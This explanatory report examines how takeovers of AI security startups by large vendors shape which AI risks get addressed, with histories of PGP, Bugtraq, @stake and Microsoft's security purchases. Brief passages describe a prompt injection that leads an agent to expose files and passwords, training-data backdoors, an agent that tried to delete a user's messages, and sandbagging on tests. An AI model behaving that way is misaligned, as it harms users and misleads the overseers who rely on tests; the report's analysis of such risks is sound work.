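# How takeovers of AI security startups by large vendors affect which safety problems get solved

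## What AI security startups sell and what a takeover changes

AI security startups are young companies whose main product protects, tests or monitors AI models, applications or agents. An agent is an AI system that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. Since 2024, large vendors, meaning established security, cloud and AI companies that sell many products to the same customers, have bought many of these startups. The Agent Security Index, a directory of tools for securing agents, listed 102 products on November 20, 2026, and 28 already belonged to an acquirer or parent company. According to Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, older security tools could not recognise attacks on AI systems, so vendors bought that capability instead of building it.

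In a takeover, the buyer gets the whole company, including its products, staff and research. The product then usually joins a suite (or "platform"), a set of security products that one vendor sells together. Joining a suite can put a good tool in front of thousands of customers who had never heard of the startup, but it can also narrow the startup's work to what fits the suite. Large vendors also buy one another, partly to win the business of securing agents, as Otto (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*.

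### The products

AI security startups sell guardrails, which are software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks whatever breaks a rule. A bank might use them with its customer chatbot to block manipulative messages from users and keep account numbers out of replies. Startups also sell model scanners. Companies often download models made by outsiders, and a scanner checks the files for malicious code or signs of tampering before anyone runs them. A third product is red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Startups sell it as a service or as software that developers run themselves before a release.

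The other products deal with agents. Rescorla (2026) explains how agents work in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. A program around the model, called the wrapper, sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. When the model needs a tool, it produces specially structured text, which the wrapper recognises and turns into an action, such as running a search or changing a file. The result goes back to the model, and the loop continues until there is an answer for the user, who may see none of the steps in between. A mistake that would only produce a bad sentence in a chatbot can therefore cause an agent to delete a folder. Nobody knows how to rule out such mistakes. Rescorla writes that current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

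That advice has created a market. Discovery tools find the agents a company is running, and permission tools set what each agent may read, change or call. Zenity, a New York startup, sells both. Its software identifies each agent, what it can access and what it is meant to do, then enforces limits, according to Otto (2026) in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*. A newer startup, AIR Security, checks agents' add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*.

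### Who pays, before and after a sale

The customers are mostly company security departments, though the evidence for this is thin and there is at least one exception. *Incumbents Bundling AI Security*, from the investor research site Sacra, describes the red-teaming startup Promptfoo as a tool for developers who test software before release, whereas the large vendor SentinelOne sells to security and IT teams that already buy its other products.

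It has not always been clear which of a customer's departments should pay for AI security. In Zorz's interview *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (2026), Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, compares AI security with the early market for fraud detection. Several departments, from payments to IT, shared responsibility for fraud, and none had money set aside for it. A startup in such a market has to persuade a customer to create a budget before it can sell anything.

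The hardest part of selling to a large company is often getting through legal review, supplier approval and the argument over a new budget line, according to Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security*. A takeover removes these hurdles when the customer already buys from the acquirer. A bank that uses Cisco's security products, for example, can add Cisco's AI protection in one renewal conversation. This is bundling, the sale of several products for one price, so that an added feature costs the customer little or nothing extra. Bundling probably gets some protection to more companies, but the product also competes less on quality because many customers will never compare it with a rival.

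A takeover can also change a startup's customers. OpenAI bought Promptfoo. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI will build the startup's testing tools into its Frontier platform and keep improving the open-source version. A company whose agents run on a model from one of OpenAI's competitors now has reason to ask whether the tools will still work as well for it.

A takeover also affects what gets built next, and F5's plans for Zenity are unusually specific. F5 sells equipment and software that sit in the path of network traffic. On its own, Zenity could enforce limits only as far as each agent platform allowed, and agents rarely stay on one platform. After the deal, Zenity's models of normal behaviour will be trained on data from F5's traffic, and F5's controls will use Zenity's information about each agent to predict its behaviour. Otto describes the aim as letting an agent read a message and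 do its job while F5's controls block a malicious instruction in the message. That would be a real technical gain, but it also commits engineers to F5's products and leaves them less time to build connections to F5's competitors.

### Seven problems

Some AI problems have no buyers like F5's customers. Seven problems cover most of what can go wrong with AI, and startups sell products to address some of them far more than others.

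*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system carries them out. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, gives the example of a calendar invite. An AI agent processes the invite and, without anyone clicking on anything, exposes files and passwords through steps it had permission to take.

*Leakage of confidential data* can happen without any attack. People send medical and financial details to chatbots, and the provider may store them indefinitely. Rescorla cites a court order that required OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times.

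*Agents with too many permissions* turn ordinary errors into damage. Rescorla gives the example of an AI safety specialist at Meta whose agent tried to delete all her messages.

*Backdoors hidden in models* are behaviours that somebody plants during training and that stay dormant until a trigger appears. For example, a model that writes software might insert a security flaw whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that a few hundred malicious documents in the training data are enough to plant a backdoor.

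*Harm from many interacting agents* can arise even when each agent follows its instructions. For example, the purchasing agents of a dozen companies could bid against one another for the same scarce part until its price rises out of control. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

*Misuse for mass harm* means getting a model's help with something like a biological weapon. Providers train their models to refuse such requests, and they also add filters. But anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out, and Rescorla reports that removing the model's trained refusals reduces its ability only slightly.

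The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that models can pursue goals their developers did not intend because training captures only part of what developers want. One warning sign from experiments is "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it does elsewhere, so developers who rely on the test would underestimate what the model can do.

### Security, safety and who bears the loss

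Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage, but a forger can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting the forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, note that negotiators of nuclear treaties also handled accidents and malicious acts separately.

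Safety and security are harder to separate in AI. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and a model that relies too readily on its input is easier to hijack. Rescorla attributes both kinds of failure to the same unpredictability, and gives the example of users who, without malice, argue with a chatbot after a needless refusal and push it past its limits.

Many people therefore use "AI safety" as the wider term, covering both protection against attackers (AI security) and the prevention of harm from the system itself. This wider sense is more useful for judging takeovers. A startup can contribute to safety by selling security and still leave much of safety untouched. Using the narrower term can also narrow the work that gets done. When the American and British governments began to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter, experts told Axios that a narrow definition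 might leave out harms such as biased decisions (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, 2025). A forum post, *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, raises the further concern that "security" will come to mean guarding AI laboratories against hostile states, and that weaknesses in the systems themselves will be overlooked.

| Problem | Does it need an attacker? | Who bears the loss? |
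|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Mostly the customer |
| Leakage of confidential data | No, though attackers can cause it | The customer and the people whose data leak |
| Agents with too many permissions | No | Mostly the customer |
| Backdoors hidden in models | Yes | The customer and its users |
| Harm from many interacting agents | No | Mostly outsiders |
| Misuse for mass harm | Yes, the user | Outsiders |
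| Models that pursue unintended goals | No | The customer in small cases, outsiders in the worst |

Customers have a reason to pay for protection against losses they bear themselves, but outsiders who may be harmed have no part in the purchase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a typical market failure, in which companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the point about AI-aided cyberattacks, whose costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and about leaks of personal information, which hurt the individual more than the firm.

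Companies that do business with one another can underinvest in safety even without a takeover. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. More safety training data lowers each firm's cost per unit, with diminishing returns. Because the provider pays for safety training before it negotiates its fee, it bears the full cost of an improvement but gets only part of the benefit, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition generally has the opposite effect on the firms, pushing them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The model counts outsiders' losses only when they damage a firm's reputation or lead to a penalty, and it excludes catastrophic risks. These results are theoretical, and the paper has no data on security startups.

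### What counts as solved

Vendors announce solutions to many of these problems, so "solved" needs a stricter meaning. A problem is solved when a tool for it exists, works against attackers who adapt, and reaches the people at risk.

Many products already defend against prompt injection. The Agent Security Index lists 17 under guardrails and prompt-injection firewalls alone. Yet attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time, according to Help Net Security. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only 6.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.5^(1/10)), and the product's vendor could truthfully advertise that it stops 93 percent of attacks. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the single-attempt figure even less informative.

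For problems without an attacker, the equivalent requirement is that a tool keeps working outside the conditions its makers tested. Sandbagging directly threatens this, because a red-teaming product can report only the behaviour it provokes.

A product's reach, meaning whom it protects, is easier to overlook. A guardrail sold in an expensive suite does nothing for a small clinic without a security department. A guardrail on one company's chatbot also doesn't help the victim of a cyberattack someone planned with a downloaded model.

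### Four effects and a missing comparison

Takeovers could help or hurt innovation, since a buyer can give a small team money and data or end its project. Interoperability, the ability of products to exchange data and work together, could improve within the buyer's suite but worsen with other vendors' products. Takeovers could also draw attention away from threats that can do great harm but are rare or strike few or poor victims. Few customers ask for protection against these threats.

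Takeovers also affect independent research, in which researchers can choose the subject and publish without the consent of the company concerned. Zenity's laboratory has more than 30 threat researchers and co-leads a public list of the top ten risks for agents, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that offers free security guidance. F5 will employ those researchers once its takeover of Zenity closes. OWASP (2026) names five former sponsors that large vendors have bought.

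The main difficulty in measuring the effects of a takeover is that nobody can observe what the startup would have done had it stayed independent. Suppose a vendor buys a guardrail company and the standalone product is gone two years later. The takeover may be the cause, but the product might have disappeared anyway. Care told Zorz that he expects standalone prompt-injection detection to be absorbed into network gateways and the model providers' own guardrails, and model scanning to become a suite feature, though he may be wrong. The startup might also have run out of money, although Care cites 62 early-stage funding rounds worth a combined $1.16 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Or it might have followed its paying customers to the same product plan that the buyer chose. Improvements are just as hard to attribute to a takeover, because a tool that improves afterward might have improved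 as much with an ordinary investment.

Startups that nobody bought are an imperfect guide to what acquired startups would have done without a takeover. Buyers pick companies for a reason, perhaps because the technology is better or the owners need to sell, so the two groups differed before any deal. Takeovers also affect the startups that remain unsold. Their founders may build a product that a large vendor would want to buy, and their customers may delay buying in the hope that a large vendor's suite will soon include the same feature at no extra charge.

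## Research groups and forums bought by security vendors, 1997–2006

Takeovers of AI security startups became common only in 2024, so it is too early to know how most of them will end. Between 1997 and 2005, large vendors bought several security companies whose work outsiders relied on and often got for free. Enough time has passed since then to compare what those buyers promised with what they did.

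### PGP and the OpenPGP standard

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program on the internet that let ordinary people encrypt email and files. He meant it for human rights work. US Customs investigated him for breaking export rules on encryption but dropped the case in 1996, and he then founded PGP Inc. to sell a commercial version. The company published the program's complete source code so that outside experts could look for back doors, or hidden ways to read encrypted messages.

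Network Associates, the renamed antivirus company McAfee Associates, announced on December 1, 1997 that it would buy PGP Inc. for about $36 million plus warrants. Network Associates (1997) planned to build a suite for corporate networks around PGP and promised to maintain the program's commitment to "strong encryption and open standards". Privacy activists were doubtful because the buyer supported key recovery, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key to a message. In an article that a subscriber named Skaggs forwarded to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned that users could no longer rely on Zimmermann's credibility.

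The promises were mostly kept for about three years. Zimmermann stayed on as an adviser, and the complete source code of each release, up to version 6.5.8, was published for review. Work on an open standard also continued. Zimmermann and PGP's chief scientist, Jon Callas, had started it in August 1997, less than four months before the sale, according to LinuxSecurity's *A Short History of the GNU Privacy Guard*. They asked the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, to publish PGP's protocol under the name OpenPGP. The result, *OpenPGP Message Format* (Callas, Donnerhacke and colleagues, 1998), came out in November 1998 and explains what a programmer needs to know to write a compatible program.

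In *Zimmermann leaves Network Associates*, Zimmermann (2001) told users that new executives had taken over the PGP division in late 2000 and decided to publish less of the code. He was sure that the current version had no back doors, but admitted that users had only his word for it until the company published the rest. IT World Canada's *PGP creator resigns from NAI* reported that Sandra England, a Network Associates executive, also promised there would never be a back door. Both may well have been right, but users could no longer check the whole program themselves and had to trust the company that sold it.

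Network Associates seems to have had trouble making money from PGP, but there is little sign that the company wanted to weaken it. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, told IT World Canada that the company had "drained the life out of the PGP brand" by trying to serve both PGP's traditional users and large corporations. The traditional users, mostly small groups content to exchange keys by hand, had little in common with the corporate customers.

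In October 2001 Network Associates began looking for a buyer for PGP's desktop and wireless products. On February 26, 2002 it told customers that it had not found a suitable buyer and was ending development and sales immediately. It kept the code, which its firewall and two other products used, according to the customer letter that Guerra (2002) forwarded to a developers' mailing list. The Register's *How we can save PGP* (2002) reported that versions for Windows XP and Mac OS X were ready but that the company would not release them. People who had moved to either system could not run the current PGP.

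### PGP under a smaller owner

PGP did better under its next owner. In August 2002 a new company, PGP Corporation, bought the desktop and wireless products and hired much of the staff who had worked on them. Callas became chief technology officer, and Zimmermann joined as an adviser. Fisher (2002), in *PGP Is Here to Stay*, reported that the company planned to publish the source code, which Network Associates had refused to do. PGP Corporation also announced PGP 8.0 for that November, with support for both new operating systems and for AES, a newer encryption method. The company had raised $14 million from two venture capital firms, according to ADTmag's *Pretty good news from PGP* (2002).

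Six months after Network Associates gave up on PGP, some of the same people were developing it again. They probably moved quickly partly because Network Associates had already paid for some of the work, if The Register was right about the finished versions. A more important reason was that PGP Corporation sold only PGP, so its engineers didn't also have to work on an antivirus program or firewall. This evidence comes from the company's launch, so it shows a return of staff and money rather than years of good research. It still counts against the idea that any change of owner is bad for a research-heavy product. It also suggests that demand for PGP was not the whole problem, since investors were willing to fund a small vendor in a market too small to interest a large one.

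### Bugtraq and its owners

Bugtraq was a mailing list for reports of software flaws that started in 1993. It allowed full disclosure, meaning members could post every detail of a flaw, including code to exploit it. In 1999 it moved to SecurityFocus, a young security company. The list's moderator, Elias Levy, told subscribers about the move in *Administrivia*, under the handle Aleph One (1999), and later became the company's chief technology officer.

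Microsoft and other software makers complained that publishing the details of vulnerabilities gave criminals the means to attack. Levy replied that if only vendors had the details, nobody else could develop countermeasures or check whether a fix worked. Academics and developers of free security tools would need permission to do their work, and he asked who would decide which of them qualified. InternetNews' *Will Symantec Keep SecurityFocus' Disclosure Policy?* recounted the argument in July 2002, when ownership of the list had become important.

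On July 17, 2002, Symantec, the maker of Norton antivirus software, announced that it would buy SecurityFocus for $75 million in cash. The main attractions were a database of vulnerabilities, which SecurityFocus licensed to other security companies, and DeepSight, a paid service that warned customers of new threats. The purchase also included Bugtraq, a mailing list that was free to read.

The same day, Levy, writing as aleph1, posted a letter meant to calm subscribers (*Administrivia*, 2002). Symantec's policy was stricter than Bugtraq's. It waited 30 days after an advisory before giving step-by-step details of a flaw, and it shared exploit code only with researchers it trusted. But according to the letter, Bugtraq would keep its separate policy because the community "must be an independent entity" to be effective.

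Many contributors were not convinced. Techdirt's *Symantec Buys SecurityFocus/BugTraq* (2002) described fears that Symantec might exaggerate some flaws to sell its products or withhold others to protect its corporate interests. Some contributors founded a noncommercial alternative called Bugdev, according to Virus Bulletin's *Bugs galore* (2002). Full Disclosure, a longer-lasting rival, also dates from July 2002, but it was not a response to the announcement, since its archive for that month already held more than a hundred messages when members started the thread *Symantec Buys SecurityFocus, among others*.

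The most specific accusation came the following spring from Secunia, a Danish security company. Its technology chief, Thomas Kristensen, said in *Symantec Defends BugTraq* (Fisher, 2003) that the moderators now "deliberately delay and partially censor the information" and that Symantec's paying customers heard of flaws first. Art Wong, a Symantec vice president who had run SecurityFocus, denied all of it and said everyone got the messages at the same time. Neither man was neutral, since Kristensen was launching a competing list and Wong was defending his employer. A comparison of when DeepSight customers and Bugtraq readers received the same warnings could have settled the matter, but Fisher's article doesn't include one.

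If Symantec did interfere, it did not drive everyone away. In 2005, three years into Symantec's ownership, Bugtraq carried 5,711 messages (Openwall, *bugtraq mailing list*, 2005), while its independent rival, Full Disclosure, carried 10,403 (Openwall, *full-disclosure mailing list*, 2005). By 2016 Bugtraq's annual total had fallen 71 percent, to 1,682 (Openwall, *bugtraq mailing list*, 2016). Full Disclosure's total fell 88 percent over the same period, to 1,240 (Openwall, 2016), so Bugtraq's decline is not good evidence that the takeover damaged it.

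Message counts don't measure quality, and the lists had different rules. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame Symantec for the decline. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* attributes the decline to social changes and to bug bounties, which are payments that companies offer people for privately reporting flaws to them.

Bugtraq's end is easier to trace to its owners. Broadcom bought parts of Symantec in late 2019 and sold some of them, including SecurityFocus, to the consulting company Accenture in 2020. *Bugtraq* (2020), an archive page, has 40 messages from February 2020, the last sent on February 25. The February date fits SecurityFocus's later explanation that updates stopped when the move to Accenture began. *Saving Bugtraq*, by the blogger jericho, dates the last post to July 26, 2019, which is too early.

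Jericho had already asked SecurityFocus and Symantec in December 2019 whether they had shut down the list, and got no answer. In May 2020 an insider offered to help. The insider took a couple of weeks just to find the Accenture unit responsible for Bugtraq, and discussion of the list's future then went on for months. By November the insider was describing "a bit of an uphill battle", and in January 2021 told jericho that the effort had failed.

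On January 15, 2021, SecurityFocus' *BugTraq Shutdown* (2021) announced that resources for the list "have not been prioritized" and that the archive would close on January 31. About thirty hours later, Accenture Security reversed the decision in *On Second Thought* (2021), citing feedback from the community and its own staff, and promised to keep the list valuable "for years to come". Jericho's contact thought a ZDNet article had caught some executives' attention. Hackaday nonetheless dates the end of the list to 2021. The list did not return until August 7, 2026, when the security researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched it as an independent service (Bugtraq, 2026).

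This could have happened even if nobody objected to anything on Bugtraq. Symantec bought SecurityFocus in 2002 for its database and warning service, and by 2020 the mailing list had been sold twice more.

### Dan Geer, @stake and L0phtCrack

Dan Geer, the chief technology officer of @stake, lost his job a year before a large vendor bought the company. @stake was a Boston security consultancy that Geer had co-founded, and it had merged with L0pht, a well-known group of hackers. Microsoft was one of @stake's clients.

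Geer was the main author of *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report he presented in Washington on September 24, 2003. It warned that the government's reliance on Microsoft had created a monoculture, in which one flaw could hit everyone at once. The next day @stake announced that Geer was "no longer associated" with the company. In the statement, quoted in *Fired or Resigned?* (Mark, 2003), @stake said it had not approved the report and did not share its opinions. Neither side would tell Mark whether Geer had resigned.

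Soon afterward, an @stake official who would not be named told Computerworld that the company had fired Geer. *More on Dan Geer* (Stormwalker, 2003) copied the quotes to the Full Disclosure mailing list. The official argued that a corporate officer should have known Microsoft was a client, and called the dismissal "a matter of ethics and respect for clients" rather than a reaction to the report's content. Chris Wysopal, the research director, agreed that varied technology is safer but found the report one-sided.

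Geer saw the report as ordinary work. In InternetNews' *Geer Says He Knew What Was @Stake*, he said he had gone to the trade group that hosted the presentation because it could get him publicity, and that it had never paid him. He denied singling out Microsoft and said, "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad." @stake representatives confirmed that he had often written about security independently before. Both Microsoft and @stake denied that Microsoft had any part in his departure.

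Even if both denials are true, the episode was bad for independent research. By the official's own account, @stake dismissed a researcher over a publication because of whom it criticised, which a company can do without a client asking. The report still came out and got more attention than it otherwise would have. The more likely loss is work that other consultants then decided not to write, which nobody can count. If the same thing had happened in 2005, people would probably have blamed Symantec, which bought @stake in 2004.

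That purchase also gave Symantec L0phtCrack, a 1997 program that tests Windows passwords by trying to guess them. Administrators used it to find weak passwords, and it had been a major source of income for L0pht, according to Decipher's *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'*. Symantec stopped selling it at some point before 2009, when Peiter Zatko and other original authors bought it back.

L0phtCrack's original developers sold it again in April 2020 to Terahash, which then failed to keep up its payments. They had the program back by June 2021, according to PortSwigger's *Original developers invite OS community to develop further capabilities*, or by July, according to SecurityWeek's *Password auditing tool L0phtCrack released open source*. Later that year they released the code for anyone to use and develop. The tool outlived two owners mainly because its developers still cared about it and were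 able to get it back.

### Sygate's home users

Sygate made firewalls, which control what a computer sends and receives over a network, and software that let companies check whether a device met their security rules before it connected. Symantec bought the company in October 2005, mainly for the device-checking software. That August, Sygate's chief executive, John De Santis, had told eWeek that Symantec would sell all of Sygate's software as stand-alone products for the time being and start integrating it in the first half of 2006.

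Symantec discontinued Sygate Personal Firewall and its Pro version on November 30, 2005. A spokesperson said the Sygate deal had brought Symantec new technology for businesses but overlapping products for consumers (Roberts, 2005, *Symantec Shelves Sygate Personal Firewall*). Pro customers got a discount on Norton, but some of them accused Symantec of killing off a competitor.

They had a point about the home products, since Symantec already sold Norton to the same people. But Symantec kept developing Sygate's business products, and one of its executives had told eWeek in October that Sygate's technology would replace Symantec's own business firewall. The takeover could therefore have improved protection for companies while taking a product away from home users, so labeling Sygate simply "continued" or "discontinued" would be incomplete.

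### Neglect, suppression and outside copies

The contributors who left Bugtraq in 2002 mostly feared that a vendor would suppress inconvenient findings, but the best-documented harm from these takeovers came from neglect. Network Associates stopped work on PGP when it could not sell it, and Bugtraq went without updates for almost a year while its owners reorganised. Only Geer was clearly punished for a publication, and he worked for an independent company. These famous cases show how shared resources can decline after a sale, but not how often, because people tend to remember the takeovers that made them angry. Suppression is also easier to hide than a list that has stopped working, so Secunia's accusation remains unresolved.

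Neglect after a takeover can take many years to show. Bugtraq still carried new reports more than seventeen years after Symantec bought it. Anyone checking in 2005 whether Symantec had kept its promise would have found a busy list, and a check on an AI security startup two years after its sale could be just as misleading.

Whether work survived a takeover depended heavily on what outsiders were allowed to copy. PGP's source code was public but not open source. Zimmermann explained in an article forwarded to the cryptography mailing list that people could change the program for their own use but not distribute the result. So when Network Associates would not release PGP for Windows XP, outsiders had no right to adapt the published code and release an XP version themselves.

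The OpenPGP standard had no such restriction, and any company can still use it without paying a licence fee. GnuPG, a free alternative to PGP, was first released on December 20, 1997, less than three weeks after Network Associates announced the PGP deal. According to *A decade of GnuPG*, that release barely worked and did not yet use the OpenPGP format. GnuPG later adopted the standard and became perhaps its best-known implementation.

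Bugtraq's old messages survived because outsiders had kept copies. When a researcher went looking for the early archives in October 2020, Solar Designer (2020) pointed him to SecLists, an outside site with messages going back to November 1993. The old posts still matter because the public catalogue of software flaws contains more than 120,000 references to the list and its website, according to the relaunched Bugtraq. But an archive only preserves existing posts, and a list also needs moderators to approve new reports.

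Independent lists could lose their moderators too. John Cartwright, who had co-founded Full Disclosure, abruptly shut it down in March 2014 after twelve years of spam, attacks and legal threats. Fyodor (2014) announced a fresh start about a week later in *Full Disclosure Mailing List*. Bugtraq was gone for years, and Brossard had to acquire its name and website before he could revive it, according to his notice as quoted on Hacker News.

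The OpenPGP standard gave GnuPG's developers the right to continue their work but no income. *A brief history of GnuPG*, published in The Conversation, describes the program as vital to online security but underfunded.

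## Security products tied to Windows and Intel processors, 2003–2017

Anyone could write an OpenPGP program without permission from PGP's owner, but antivirus makers have always depended on the companies that make the operating system and processor their products run on. A change to either can stop those products working. From 2003 Microsoft bought several makers of security software, and in 2010 Intel agreed to buy McAfee. These deals gave each company security products to sell alongside the operating system or processors that other makers' products depended on.

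Such a company can favour its own product on price by bundling it with something customers already buy. It can also turn the product on by default, so that customers must act to use anything else. Or it can give its own engineers technical access that competitors get late or never. This last method is a form of tying, which means making one product work only, or work better, with another from the same vendor.

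### How a free tool displaces a better one

A free bundled tool can displace a better one on price alone, as this example with invented numbers shows. A firm expects attacks to cost it $1 million a year. A specialist tool would prevent 92 percent of those losses, or $920,000, for $150,000 a year, so it is well worth buying. Then the vendor of the firm's security suite adds a similar tool that prevents 80 percent of the losses, or $800,000, at no extra charge. The specialist tool would now prevent only another $120,000 of losses and still cost $150,000, so the firm doesn't buy it.

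The firm's choice is sensible, because the free tool leaves it $800,000 better off than no protection would, while the specialist tool left it $770,000 better off. But its yearly losses from attacks have risen from $80,000 to $200,000. If each dollar it loses also costs its customers 50 cents, through leaked data for instance, the specialist tool would prevent another $180,000 of harm for $150,000. The firm still has no reason to buy it, because a third of that benefit would go to its customers.

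The result would change if the firm expected to lose more than $1.25 million a year, because the extra 12 points would again be worth paying $150,000 for. The specialist could also cut its price below $120,000. It can probably afford this for a while because another copy of its software costs little to supply, but it would have at least a fifth less revenue from each customer to spend on research.

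The calculation also assumes that the specialist tool catches everything the free one catches. If the two tools missed attacks independently, only 1.6 percent of losses would get past both (0.20 × 0.08). The specialist tool would then add $184,000 in value, and the firm should buy it. To be worth its price, the specialist tool has to stop three quarters of what the free one lets through. A startup in this position does better to look for attacks the suite misses than to be slightly better at everything.

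The table shows how outcomes differ by firm size for the same invented tools and prices, assuming that every firm already pays for the suite and that the specialist tool catches everything the free one does.

| Firm's expected losses a year | Before the suite adds its tool | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $163,000 | No tool | Free tool |
| About $163,000 to $1.25 million | Specialist tool | Free tool |
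| Above $1.25 million | Specialist tool | Both tools |

The smallest firms benefit because they get protection for the first time, and the largest firms keep using the specialist's tool, at least at first. But the specialist has lost all its mid-sized customers and may no longer earn enough to keep improving that tool.

### Microsoft's purchases and free protection

On June 10, 2003, Microsoft agreed to buy the technology of GeCAD, a small antivirus company in Bucharest. Microsoft planned to sell its own antivirus products but also promised to improve Windows' support for other vendors' products (Microsoft, 2003). *Microsoft Buys Antivirus Vendor* (Bekker, 2003) noted that the company's intentions were vague. Mike Nash, a Microsoft vice president, was already reassuring partners such as Symantec.

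Microsoft had a good reason to enter the antivirus market. It said in a press release, which Neowin reposted as *Microsoft Buys Antivirus Technology From GeCAD Software*, that only a "limited percentage" of customers had up-to-date protection. In *Antivirus Expertise Acquired*, Cherry (2003) wrote that Microsoft thought it could be better than antivirus vendors at persuading people to use such software and keep it current. He also saw the purchase as part of a trend of moving separate products into the operating system.

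In December 2004 Microsoft bought Giant Company Software, which made an anti-spyware program, and by January 6 Microsoft had released one under its own name, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Microsoft’s AntiVirus Strategy Secure?*. In February 2005 Microsoft agreed to buy Sybari, which protected mail servers. Sybari's software could run several companies' antivirus engines at once, so one engine might catch an attack that another missed (Cherry, 2005, *Microsoft Acquires Sybari Software*).

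Microsoft completed its purchase of Sybari in June 2005 and by early July had dropped the Unix and Linux versions of Sybari's products while continuing to sell the Windows versions, according to Directions on Microsoft (2005). It had apparently done the same with GeCAD's Linux product two years earlier, judging by a Computerworld headline, *Microsoft to kill popular Linux antivirus product* (2003). Sygate's home users lost their firewall because Symantec already sold one, but Microsoft probably dropped these products because it had little to gain from making a competing operating system safer.

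Microsoft launched Windows Defender in 2005 and has included it with Windows since Vista, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and Kaspersky make love, not war by settling antitrust complaint* (2017). It dealt only with spyware at first and became a full antivirus program in Windows 8, in 2012.

Nobody can say exactly how many people this protected who would otherwise have had no protection, but by 2010 they may have been a fairly small share of PC owners. The European Commission's decision on Intel and McAfee, *Case No COMP/M.5984* (2011), includes an economic estimate that more than 90 percent of PCs had some protection. That figure may be too high if it counts programs whose subscriptions had run out. The Commission also found that consumers often could not or would not compare how well security products worked, and according to an estimate in a McAfee document, 40 to 50 percent of those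 who had such a product used a free one. These consumers probably benefit more from a decent program that is already running than from a better one they would never install.

### Access to the Windows kernel

Microsoft's dispute with Symantec and McAfee in 2006 was about access to the Windows kernel, the central part of the operating system. The kernel starts programs, manages memory and lets software use the hardware. Security companies had long modified it while it was running so that they could monitor other programs. A feature called Kernel Patch Protection, or PatchGuard, stopped this on 64-bit versions of Windows. It checks whether anything has altered important parts of the kernel, and shuts the computer down if so.

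In *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection*, Scott Field, who worked on kernel security, gave Microsoft's reasons for blocking modifications to the kernel. Malicious programs called rootkits modify it to hide from antivirus software, and even well-meant modifications could crash the whole machine. Microsoft had always discouraged modifying the kernel, and 64-bit Windows offered a chance to end the practice before much software depended on it. Field added that the rule also applied to Microsoft's own security products.

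Symantec agreed that the kernel needed protection and did not ask Microsoft to remove PatchGuard. It was concerned about behaviour blocking, which stops a program because of what it does rather than because its file matches a known virus. Windows programs rely on more than 400 basic functions, such as opening a file or adding a user account. Symantec's products intercepted calls to these functions in the kernel and decided whether to allow them. Ordinary file scanning would still work under PatchGuard, but Symantec saw no supported way to do behaviour blocking. Its products that relied on intercepting calls in the kernel were on more than 200 million desktops.

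Symantec wanted new interfaces that only certified security companies could use. Field replied that Microsoft had no reliable way to tell good software from bad, and that an attacker could package a trusted company's product with something malicious. Symantec countered that Microsoft was already making that distinction, because 64-bit Vista required signed drivers (programs that run inside the kernel). Field's argument is stronger here, since a signature identifies who made a driver but can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Symantec was more convincing when it pointed out that some attackers had already found ways around PatchGuard, while a legitimate company that did the same risked crashing its customers' computers at the next Microsoft update.

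Security companies disagreed about whether they needed more access. Sophos, a smaller competitor, had built its own defence against suspicious behaviour using the interfaces Microsoft already supplied, according to TechCentral.ie's *Symantec and McAfee ‘should have prepared better’ for Vista* (2006). Sophos stood to benefit from its rivals' trouble, but its product is still evidence that Symantec overstated the problem. A Symantec engineer made a milder claim in Computerworld's *Competitors bicker over Vista security features*, saying he expected some of the company's protections to be "somewhat degraded".

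McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times. It also objected to its lack of access to Windows Security Center, the part of Windows that warns people about security problems, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006). As of October 3, neither McAfee nor Symantec had formally complained to the European Commission (*McAfee, Symantec Think Vista Unfair* (2006)), but the Commission had been reviewing Windows Vista since the spring and in September advised Microsoft to make changes.

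Microsoft announced the changes on October 13, and its general counsel, Brad Smith, described them in the *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006). PatchGuard would stay, but Microsoft would create new kernel interfaces for security vendors. Windows Security Center would suppress a warning when another company's program was already giving the same one, and resume it if that program stopped. Vista's welcome screen would link to other companies' security products beside the link to Microsoft's. Microsoft made these changes worldwide.

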